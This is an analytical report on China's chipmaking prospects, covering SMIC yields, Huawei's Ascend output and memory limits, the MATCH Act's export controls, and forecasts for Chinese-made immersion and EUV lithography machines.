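Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's future N+4 process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, on par with TSMC's 5 nm process, if SMIC shrank its circuit cells and used quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer. Each change is plausible alone, but together they would make N+4 harder than N+3 was. Multipatterning therefore has no sharp limit at 5 nm, but the cost of each working chip rises.

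### Why a phone chip is easier than an AI chip

In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that N+3 works for phones but is not viable for data-centre AI chips, because yields would be too low on such large pieces of silicon. The simplest yield formula shows why size matters so much:

Y = exp(−D × A)

Y is the yield, the chance that a die (one of the pieces of silicon that the fab cuts from a wafer) has no defects if defects fall at random. D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and A is the area of the die. SMIC does not publish its defect density, so the two densities below are illustrative.

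| Die | Area | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 1.2 cm² | 70% | 89% |
| One of the two dies in an Ascend 950 | 4 cm² | 30% | 67% |
| Large AI die | 8 cm² | 9% | 45% |

A process that loses fewer than a third of its phone chips can thus lose nine in ten large AI dies.

Huawei has partly avoided this problem by using smaller dies. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 6.7 cm² each, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 4 cm². Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. Two 4 cm² dies have the same total area as one 8 cm² die, but the fab can test them first and join only the good ones. At 0.3 defects per cm², a wafer of the smaller dies yields more than three times as many finished chips as a wafer of 8 cm² dies, before any losses in packaging.

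Epoch AI also reports that SMIC makes the 950 on N+3 and that one version was in mass production by early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with TechInsights' assessment. TechInsights may still be right that the process would fail commercially in an open market. Huawei's customers cannot count on getting Nvidia's chips, so Huawei can sell them chips made with a process that TSMC's customers would reject. The formula is also somewhat too pessimistic for AI chips, because designers can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip.

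### Output in 2026 and 2027

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips. It compares their computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip that began shipping in 2022) with the same total arithmetic speed on paper. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. With the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, the share would be 6 percent.

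About a third of these chips use memory that Huawei cannot count on getting again. Roughly 430,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in before 2026, and another 80,000 depend on HBM smuggled in during 2026. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The other 750,000 are a version of the 950 with slower memory, which a Chinese supplier can probably provide.

Huawei has announced two new chips for 2027, the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The new chips do not end the memory shortage. Epoch AI's model implies that Chinese HBM alone would support roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and about 1 million in 2028, with 2027 somewhere in between. Nvidia's output would approach 100 million by 2028, so Huawei's share would stay around 1 percent. Smuggled HBM and chips with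 slower memory would add to Huawei's output.

Other Chinese designers add to the total. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon, the best known of them, aims for 500,000 AI chips in 2026. But Cambricon also needs SMIC's production lines and the same scarce memory.

Estimates of Chinese output differ partly because some count dies and others count finished chips. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026, including those for 600,000 910Cs, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. At two dies per chip, that would make only about 800,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million. The 750,000 chips with slower memory may explain most of the gap.

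Estimates also differ because of stockpiles. CSIS projected 1.9 million of Huawei's Ascend chips for 2024 and 2025 combined, while SemiAnalysis estimates reported by The Decoder add up to 1.3 million. Huawei had acquired over 2.9 million dies from TSMC despite the export controls, so output in those years depended heavily on how fast it used them and is weak evidence of how many dies SMIC could make.

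Analysts also disagree about what limits production. TechInsights stresses SMIC's yields. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck, with capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A rough calculation supports SemiAnalysis. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of 4 cm². At a yield of 30 percent, about 43 of them work, enough for 21 Ascends at two dies each. Making 1.5 million Ascends a year would then take about 6,000 wafers a month, a tenth of SMIC's forecast capacity for 2026, so even with poor yields, memory would limit production before wafers did.

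Some estimates count all the computing power China can use, whoever made the chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects that total to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The total includes legal imports, smuggled chips and rented capacity in foreign data centres. About 65 percent of it would run on American designs, which leaves at most about 3.1 million H100-equivalents in 2027 from Chinese-designed chips accumulated over several years.

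Counting in H100-equivalents probably overstates Huawei's position, because Nvidia's software gets more out of each chip. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Huawei does better when output is measured by how fast the chips can move data to and from memory, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when running a model. By that measure, Huawei reaches about 3 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028, instead of 1 percent.

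### The imported machines and the MATCH Act

SMIC's 7 nm lines use ASML's NXT:2000i-class immersion machines and a comparable Nikon model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Chinese-made immersion machines are only entering trials. Chinese fabs bought heavily while they could, and China accounted for 41 percent of ASML's system sales in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts China's share for 2026 at 20 percent.

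The Netherlands already requires export licences for some immersion lithography machines. According to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, it took over licensing of two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from Washington in September 2024. Servicing is a bigger gap in the controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may, even when they can no longer sell the same machine there. The Trump administration had not substantively updated the chip controls when ChinaTalk examined the MATCH Act in mid-2026.

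The MATCH Act would close much of this gap. It would ban sales of immersion machines to anyone in China and impose stricter rules on SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC by name. Controls on SMIC alone would miss part of the production, because SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the Chinese government's direction, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Allies would have 150 days to align their rules, and the Senate text allows a possible extension of up to 90 days.

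The Dutch government still opposes the bill. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing in November 2026 that the aim was to stop it from passing. IO+ estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that the last of the congressional leaders whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Earlier versions would have blocked ASML from maintaining restricted machines at the named companies' fabs, but negotiators softened this so that ASML could apply for American permission.

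That change could matter more than the ban on sales. China makes all its advanced chips on machines it already owns, which need ASML's maintenance to keep yields up. If Washington grants most service licences, the Act will mainly limit how far China can expand production. If it refuses them, existing output could shrink too, though Chinese fabs are already preparing for this with independent engineers and grey-market parts.

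### What would make China a large supplier

China has to meet its own demand before it can supply many others. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in 2026 that the company could not make enough chips even for China and was not planning a wider push abroad, though it ships to a few foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

The Institute for Progress's figures imply that the computing power available to China will grow by about 4.2 million H100-equivalents between 2026 and 2027. To supply that growth with its own chips, China would have to make nearly five times what Huawei makes in 2026, and more if today's shortages are holding demand down. To become a large exporter as well, it might need to make about 10 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly a tenth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

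China would struggle to make 10 million H100-equivalents without EUV, even with enough memory. An Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so China would need 20 million of them. At 0.3 defects per cm², that would take about 77,000 wafers a month, almost all the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC in 2027. At 0.1 defects per cm², it would take about 35,000. Better Ascend chips would not reduce the number of wafers much, because SMIC's next process is only about 20 percent denser and Huawei will have to get most of its planned gains from putting more silicon in each chip.

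Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 passes this mark, with 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents from Huawei. It assumes that China starts 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026. Nvidia will probably have grown by then too, but a third country that cannot buy from Nvidia would care more about whether Huawei had chips to spare than about Huawei's market share.

China needs far fewer chips to train a few advanced models of its own. CSIS argues that China only has to gather enough chips for one laboratory, and that it could already match clusters of about 100,000 processors, the size of the largest American training runs when CSIS was writing. Huawei's output for 2026 equals several such clusters on paper. CSIS expects this approach to fail once a single training run takes millions of chips, which it thinks could happen by 2030. China would then need many more wafers and more immersion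 machines to print them.

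## China's own immersion lithography machines

If a Chinese company could build immersion machines good enough to replace ASML's and Nikon's, Dutch and Japanese export rules would no longer limit how many 7 nm wafers China can print. A Chinese company reportedly began making immersion machines in July 2026. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would not have its own immersion machines working at 7 nm on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

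### From SMEE to Aishengna

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) started in 2002 with a state assignment to build a dry DUV machine, which prints through air instead of water. It fell well short, and the government launched a second programme in 2008. SMEE earned about $50 million from a machine with an older, 248 nm light source before dropping it for lack of interest. It built a prototype of a 90 nm machine in 2011, but hardly any chipmakers bought it, according to the AI Futures Project. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". SMEE's packaging equipment sold better, and in 2025 it moved that business into a new firm, AMIES.

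SMEE also promised an immersion machine, the SSA800, for 28 nm chips. An anonymous industry expert quoted in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* said that SMEE had been promising a 28 nm machine "in six months" for about ten years. In December 2023 a shareholder announced online that the machine was ready, but the post soon disappeared. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* advises caution about such announcements, because years of rumours about Chinese lithography advances have turned out to be false.

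SMEE may have done better with dry machines than this history suggests. In November 2026 it exhibited a new generation and claimed that Chinese companies supply more than 90 percent of the key components, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). SMEE also says its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines, as Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reported. Just a dozen machines could reach that total in little more than a year, since a machine that prints 100 wafers an hour and runs 92 percent of the time, the rate SMEE claims, handles about 800,000 a year.

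HK01's *國產化率破90%突破封鎖 新一代光刻機步入量產 關鍵部件全自主* identifies the new models as the SSC800 and SSB800, both dry rather than immersion machines. The names are easily confused, and when China's science ministry ordered an SSC800 in December 2025, rumours spread that it was the 28 nm SSA800. The order specified alignment to within 15 nm, six times looser than ASML's best immersion machines achieve.

Yuliangsheng, a younger company founded in 2022, moved faster. It belongs to SiCarrier, a toolmaker that spun out of Huawei. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm immersion machine, meaning one that can print the features of a 28 nm chip in a single exposure. SMIC hoped to use it in production from 2027. Yuliangsheng had delivered three machines for testing by late 2025, according to an unconfirmed account in Tom's Hardware.

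On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. The next day, Reuters identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in a story The Straits Times ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), and it has since taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Reuters' source said the machine needed further testing and was still far from matching ASML's.

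Little has been reported since then. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines. This may be premature, since Reuters had described the deliveries as still to come two days earlier. Neither Aishengna nor its customers appear to have published test results by November.

### How the AI Futures Project got to the mid-2030s

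The AI Futures Project forecasts when Chinese-made immersion machines capable of 7 nm production will enter large-scale commercial use. It chose this milestone because a machine can print a few working chips years before a fab can earn money with it. Its two methods both add a number of years taken from history to a Chinese starting date.

The industry method takes the time that the world's chip industry needed and counts it from the start of China's effort:

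forecast = Chinese start + (world finish − world start).

The product method finds the old ASML machine that most resembles China's current one, then adds the years ASML took from there:

forecast = year of Chinese machine + (ASML finish − year of similar ASML machine).

Each method has an early and a late version.

| Version | Chinese starting point | Historical period | Years | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
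| Industry, early | SMEE starts, 2002 | First DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 30 | 2032 |
| Industry, late | SMEE's first 248 nm machine, 2011 | ASML's first 248 nm machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 27 | 2038 |
| Product, early | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | ASML's machines of 2007 to its NXT:1980Di (2015) | 8 | 2033 |
| Product, late | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 11 | 2036 |

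The midpoints are 2035 for the industry method and between 2034 and 2035 for the product method. The same methods give the late 2030s or later for Chinese EUV. The ranges don't come with probabilities, so the forecast does not rule out 2031 or 2039.

The early product date doesn't quite fit the milestone because it is based on ASML's progress up to 2015, when the company shipped a machine capable of 7 nm. TSMC did not sell 7 nm chips in volume until 2018. If China matched ASML's pace, it would have a good enough machine in 2033, and commercial production would follow around 2036.

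### How much one company's history can tell us

The two methods give nearly the same estimate, but they are not independent. Both measure how long the same technology took to reach TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. If ASML's history is a poor guide to China's progress, both estimates are wrong.

ASML may have been slow for reasons that don't apply to China. Aishengna's customers want 7 nm machines now, but nobody wanted one in 2007. Chipmakers moved to each new node as it became profitable, and ASML improved its machines to keep pace. Part of the 27 or 30 years therefore reflects how fast the market moved rather than how hard the engineering was.

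Other differences make the forecast too optimistic. ASML came out of an existing project at the electronics company Philips, while SMEE started more or less from scratch, as the AI Futures Project admits. The starting dates are also debatable. Counting 30 years from the second state programme in 2008, not SMEE's beginnings in 2002, moves the early industry date from 2032 to 2038.

Nikon could provide a second case, since it also built immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips. The AI Futures Project leaves it out because ASML has 98.7 percent of the market, but that is a weak reason. Nikon's small share shows how hard it is to compete with ASML for customers, whereas Aishengna mainly has to sell to Chinese fabs that may lose access to ASML. It would still help to know how long Nikon took to make a machine that worked well enough, even though few fabs bought it.

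The product method's result depends heavily on which year's ASML machine the Chinese one resembles, and observers disagree. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's machine with the NXT:1950i, which the AI Futures Project dates to 2009. The Swiss bank UBS thinks China's abilities in 2026 match ASML's in about 2004, according to TrendForce.

| Who made the comparison | Chinese year | Similar ASML year | Machine capable of 7 nm | Commercial 7 nm production |
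|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | 2025 | 2009 | 2031 | 2034 |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | 2007 | 2033 | 2036 |
| UBS | 2026 | 2004 | 2037 | 2040 |

UBS itself expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, between 2028 and 2031, which is much earlier than in the last row. UBS may expect China to catch up much faster than ASML advanced, partly because Chinese patents on light sources and lasers have surged. It may also be counting machines that are not good enough for 7 nm.

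### Did the July reports refute the forecast?

*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), on ChinaTechNews, contrasted the AI Futures Project's forecast with news that the first machines would ship in 2026. The project did not write "at the earliest", and the earliest date in its forecast is 2032. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gave 2038 for the first viable 7 nm machine, which is the latest date in the forecast's range.

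Aishengna has started building a 28 nm machine in small numbers, and the first ones are going to fabs for testing, but the forecast concerns a different event. Tom's Hardware reports that the machine can reach 7 nm with multipatterning, but nobody has published how accurately it aligns one exposure with the next or how many wafers it prints in an hour. JP Morgan's analysts similarly said that building a handful of machines does not show that they can stay accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of wafer runs.

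The AI Futures Project had also anticipated much of the news in its forecast. It knew that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's prototype and that the company hoped for mass production in 2027. It expected the 2027 machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i. ASML needed six years to get from that machine to one capable of 7 nm, and TSMC's production came nine years after the NXT:1950i. Adding those periods to 2027 gives 2033 and 2036, the same dates as before. If the machines Aishengna is making in 2026 are already as good as the NXT:1950i, this method moves the dates up by about a year, to 2032 and 2035.

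The shift could be somewhat larger, because Chinese fabs have long avoided domestic lithography machines and three of the largest are now due to take some. Merging the Yuliangsheng and SMEE teams may also help, since China had been spreading its engineers and money across rival projects. But there is no evidence yet that the machines work well, which a shift of two or three years would require.

Many commentators played down the news by comparing Aishengna's five machines with the 130 or so immersion machines that ASML ships in a year. For AI chips this comparison is misleading, because a few good machines would be enough to matter. Suppose that a Chinese machine printed 165 wafers an hour, half the rate of ASML's best, and ran 80 percent of the time. There are about 730 hours in a month, so if each finished wafer took 60 exposures, the machine could support

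165 × 0.8 × 730 / 60 ≈ 1,600 wafers a month.

Five such machines would support 8,000 wafers a month, more than Huawei needs for all its Ascend processors in 2026 even at poor yields. Twenty-five would support 40,000, half of the advanced capacity SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC in 2027. The machines' quality is therefore a better reason for doubt than their number. Building more of them will also be hard. 段 reports in *中國國產DUV正式量產！艾司摩爾霸主地位不保？* that SemiAnalysis thinks investors underestimate this problem most.

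Domestic machines could also help China make AI chips before those machines can print the finest layers. If SMIC used Aishengna's machines for the coarser layers of its 7 nm chips, or for whole 28 nm chips, it could keep more of its ASML machines for the finest layers. China's output of AI chips could then grow years before the milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecast, even if that forecast is correct.

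### Japanese parts and ASML's view

The new machines still use some critical components from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers of other parts have slowed production in 2026, TrendForce reports. China also depends on foreign photoresist. A coalition that wanted to close off immersion lithography would still need only the Netherlands and Japan, if Japan stopped selling these parts as well as Nikon's machines. Once Chinese companies can make the parts and the photoresist themselves, those two countries will no longer be enough.

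ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that the likelihood of major competition from China was "still pretty low" and that people had been raising the prospect for 25 years, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reports that he also said Chinese toolmakers lacked motivation, but that he expects them to become much more motivated if they lose access to ASML's machines. Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said at the same time that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development.

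Both statements suit ASML, which wants to reassure its investors and keep selling to China. They are also compatible, since a ban could bring a Chinese machine forward by several years and still leave it a long way off. The same Global Times article quotes a Chinese analyst, Xiang Ligang, who expects China's lithography industry to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030, though he doesn't specify a node.

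### Evidence that would settle the matter

The clearest proof that China's immersion lithography machines work would be SMIC or CXMT using them in volume to print critical layers, which have the finest features. Tom's Hardware suggests watching for production wafers with published speed and yield, and for deliveries close to the 20 machines planned for 2027.

Deliveries alone would prove less than they once did. Since the end of 2025, Chinese fabs that add capacity have had to buy at least half of the new equipment from domestic suppliers, so a fab might order a lithography machine to meet the quota and then use it only for easy work. Repeat orders from SMIC would be more convincing, especially if SMIC could have bought from ASML instead.

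Outsiders may find it hard to tell which layers China's machines print. Taking a chip apart reveals how fine its wiring is, but usually not who made the machine that printed it. If the MATCH Act stops ASML's sales, SMIC's output will be a rougher test. SMIC could raise its 7 nm output for a while by improving yields or switching ASML machines from older chips to 7 nm. If output kept growing after those gains ran out, the most likely explanation would be that SMIC was using Chinese machines.

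## When China will have working EUV machines

Better immersion machines would let China make more 7 nm chips, but finer chips would still take more and more patterning passes. An EUV machine prints in one exposure a pattern that takes an immersion machine several. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. If China built its own, the states that control exports of ASML's machines could no longer keep China from making chips at 5 nm and below.

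### How an EUV machine works

EUV light comes from plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. Air and glass both absorb the light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. In ASML's design, printing a layer goes like this:

1. A nozzle fires droplets of molten tin into a chamber, and laser pulses strike the tin 50,000 times a second. The tin becomes plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius and gives off EUV light.
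2. A curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light and focuses it to a point where it enters the rest of the machine. Engineers call this point the intermediate focus.
3. More mirrors spread the light over the mask, which is itself a mirror with the circuit pattern on it.
4. Another set of mirrors shrinks the reflected pattern and focuses it on the wafer.
5. Two moving platforms, called stages, carry the mask and the wafer past the light in step, and the photoresist on the wafer records the pattern.

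Cymer develops the light source, and the German firm Trumpf supplies the lasers. *Advances in EUV light sources* (Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues, 2012) reported that Cymer's sources at chipmakers produced 20 watts, too little for manufacturing. ASML bought Cymer the next year, when the source was delaying the whole machine. More power requires a stronger laser, very regular tin droplets, and some way to keep tin off the collector mirror, which gradually reflects less light as debris settles on it.

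Zeiss makes the mirrors, and each takes months. A mirror for EUV is a stack of very thin layers whose weak reflections add up, but even a good one absorbs about 30 percent of the light that hits it. If each mirror reflects a fraction R, then after *n* mirrors the share left is

Rⁿ.

If ten mirrors each reflect 70 percent of the light that hits them, 2.8 percent of it reaches the wafer, compared with 1.3 percent if they each reflect 65 percent. A copied machine with slightly worse mirrors would therefore need a light source about twice as strong to print at the same speed. The mirrors must also have almost exactly the right shape, or the pattern blurs.

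China cannot order these parts. The Zeiss subsidiary that makes the EUV optics works only with ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it, and ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, according to the AI Futures Project.

ASML develops the stages and assembles the machine. Fabs get their masks and resist from other companies, but both have to suit the machine, as do pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off the mask. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Star (*China’s EUV goals not likely this decade*) that getting all this to work together, down to controlling stray particles and the hydrogen inside the machine, takes decades of accumulated know-how.

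### The Shenzhen prototype

China's most advanced known EUV machine is in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) revealed it, citing people with knowledge of the project. Former ASML engineers reverse-engineered ASML's machines to build it, finishing in early 2025. When the article was published, the machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

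The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The engineers tried and failed to match ASML's size, so they made the prototype much larger to get more power. Its main weakness is the optics. An institute in Changchun got the machine running by finding a way to feed the light into its optical system, but the team has not been able to obtain mirrors like those from Zeiss.

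Many of the parts are foreign. The team salvages components from older ASML machines, buys others second-hand through intermediaries, and uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble lithography components while cameras film their desks, and they receive a bonus for each successful reassembly. Working with these parts is a good way to learn how they function, but salvage and second-hand purchases are a poor way to supply a production line because the number of old machines is limited and any batch could be the last.

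The account relies on anonymous sources but is more specific than most news about Chinese lithography. Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei would start EUV trial production that year and mass production in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source ever confirmed this. By about August 2026, there was still no sign that the Shenzhen machine had exposed a wafer.

### Chinese light sources

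Several Chinese groups are working on the light source. Their power figures are hard to compare with ASML's because the groups measure the light at the plasma, before any losses, while ASML measures it at the intermediate focus.

| Light source | Date | EUV power | Where measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's demonstration machines | 2007 | about 10 W | intermediate focus |
| Cymer's source in an early ASML machine | 2012 | up to 11 W | in use on wafers |
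| ASML's first commercial sources | 2018–2019 | about 250 W | intermediate focus |
| ASML's production sources | 2026 | about 600 W | intermediate focus |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 2026 | about 100 W | unclear |
| Langdao Silex | 2026 | over 15 W | apparently at the plasma |

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up that former Tsinghua University researchers founded in 2024, showed its EUV light source at a trade fair in autumn 2026 without switching it on. The company claims that 90 percent of the components are Chinese, but hasn't said whether it is counting parts or their value. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* presumed that the company measured the source's 15 watts at the plasma, because Langdao has not shown a complete system for collecting the light. Langdao's specifications also suggest this, because a 1,000-watt laser that turns 2 percent of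 its power into EUV light makes 20 watts, which leaves little room for losses if 15 watts were to reach the scanner.

Langdao expects to commercialise its EUV light source in three to five years. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. ASML and Cymer took about six years to get from 11 watts to between 125 and 150 watts, which was still too little for volume production. Langdao is starting from less than 11 watts, if the guess about how its 15 watts were measured is right.

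Harbin's 100 watts looks much closer to ASML's power, but its source is a different type. A laser vaporises tin, and an electric discharge heats the vapour into plasma. *Characteristics of laser induced discharge tin plasma and its extreme ultraviolet radiation* describes such sources as bright, simple, cheap and promising for inspecting masks. ASML's first demonstration machines also used discharge sources, but its production machines do not. Chinese researchers also haven't skipped every step that ASML took. An earlier Harbin prototype, described in the institute's *13.5 nm放电Xe等离子体极紫外光源*, ran on xenon, which ASML gave up for tin.

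A team in Shanghai led by Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, generates EUV light with a solid-state laser instead of the usual carbon dioxide laser. Their source converts 3.42 percent of the laser's power into EUV light, but a commercial source needs about 5.5 percent, so the laser would have to be about 60 percent more powerful to produce the same amount of light.

The latest entrant, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November 2026, according to iXBT.com's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). That is roughly a thirtieth of the price of one ASML machine, so it can fund research but not a scanner. EUVIC too wants to use solid-state lasers, and it plans to replace the single large collector with an array of small mirrors.

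Weak sources like these may bring a Chinese EUV industry closer by helping its suppliers develop and test materials, even if none of the sources ever goes into a lithography machine. EUVIC's and Langdao's would both be suitable for developing photoresist. Chinese companies have barely started on resist for EUV, and they could hardly test it without EUV light of their own.

### What each forecast counts as success

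The AI Futures Project forecasts when Chinese machines will make chips at 5 nm or better in large-scale commercial production. It uses the same two methods as for immersion machines. The world's chip industry took 23 years, from 1997, when an American consortium began commercial EUV development, to 2020, when TSMC used EUV for its 5 nm chips. China made EUV a national goal in 2015, but its serious effort arguably began in 2021, when Huawei took a central role. That gives

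2015 + 23 = 2038 and 2021 + 23 = 2044.

The other method compares the Shenzhen prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, which were 12 to 14 years away from TSMC's 5 nm production:

2025 + 12 = 2037 and 2025 + 14 = 2039.

The comparison may overstate how advanced the prototype is. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. If the Shenzhen machine is closer to that one, the gap to 2020 is 19 years and the forecast becomes 2044. The method also relies on a single example, the company that succeeded. Nikon and Canon also worked on EUV but never brought a machine to market, so the dates apply only if China succeeds at all.

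ASML's history is in one respect a better guide to China's EUV timeline than to its immersion timeline, because part of ASML's delay with immersion machines came from the pace of the market. With EUV, chipmakers already had Cymer's light sources in their fabs in 2012 and were waiting for more power. Most of the delay after that came from engineering, much of which China will also have to do.

Forecasts that seem to contradict these dates are often about an easier event.

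| Who | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Patel | Pre-commercial machines | by 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | A commercial light source | 2029–2031 |
| Ahn | A machine for high-volume production | after 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Commercial production at 5 nm or better | 2037–2044 |

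The government's 2028 target is compatible with the AI Futures Project's dates. ASML took ten years to get from its first full prototype in 2010 to TSMC's 5 nm production. If the Shenzhen machine became a full prototype in 2028 or 2030, the same interval would put comparable production in 2038 or 2040. Patel's prediction is even easier to meet, and the Shenzhen prototype arguably already does.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, put China 10 to 15 years behind in 2024 and repeated the figure in a podcast in November 2026, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). His figure describes a lag, which can stay constant while both sides advance, rather than a countdown to a working machine, which should have dropped to between 8 and 13 years by then. If China moved at the industry's pace, it would reach today's leading edge between 2036 and 2041. In September a senior manager at Zeiss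 also put the gap at about 15 years, as Rahmoune (2026), in *Machine EUV*, and *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026) both reported. Both executives are well informed, but their companies sell the machines that China is trying to replace.

Three other forecasts are hard to compare. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University asked seven experts when China would have an "internationally competitive" lithography industry. China could make chips with its own EUV machines for years without meeting that standard if the machines were too expensive to sell abroad. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when China will make a "fully functional" EUV machine, and a single prototype might count. The AI Futures Project thinks the answers to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's questions depend on wording in a similar way.

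### Could China beat ASML's pace?

China can follow a route that ASML has already proved. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that a Chinese light source was "technically feasible" and only a matter of time. The former ASML staff China has recruited matter even more, because they know what went wrong while ASML was developing the technology. CSET's experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to inspection machines combined. The recruits in Shenzhen work under false names, and signing bonuses in China's recruitment drive started at $420,000 to $700,000.

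AI is harder to judge. It can already help with the software and might later help with simulations and experiments, but how much time this saves depends on how much of the work it reaches. Suppose that a project would take T years without AI, and that AI makes a share *s* of the work go *a* times faster. The project then takes

T × (1 − *s* + *s* / *a*).

If the project takes 13 years, the middle of the range from ASML's demonstration machines, commercial production in China starts in 2038. If AI makes 30 percent of the work ten times faster, the project takes about nine and a half years and production starts in about 2034. If AI speeds up 60 percent of the work by the same factor, production starts in 2031. In the 30 percent case, even infinitely fast AI would save only about five more months.

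The lower share seems more realistic for the next few years. Polishing and coating a mirror takes months, and ASML spent more than a decade finding faults by running real wafers. Simulations could cut the number of mirrors and wafers that engineers need, but only after someone has measured enough real ones to trust the simulation. ASML and Zeiss can also use AI, which would preserve their lead but wouldn't delay the year China makes its own 5 nm chips.

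The strongest reason to expect a slower pace is that the machine won't work until every part does. If China had an 80 percent chance of mastering each of the source, optics, stages, masks and resist by 2035, and those chances were independent, it would have only a 33 percent chance of mastering all five. The true figure would be higher because the chances are not fully independent, since money and talent help with all five. But the example shows why progress on the light source alone does little to bring the expected date forward.

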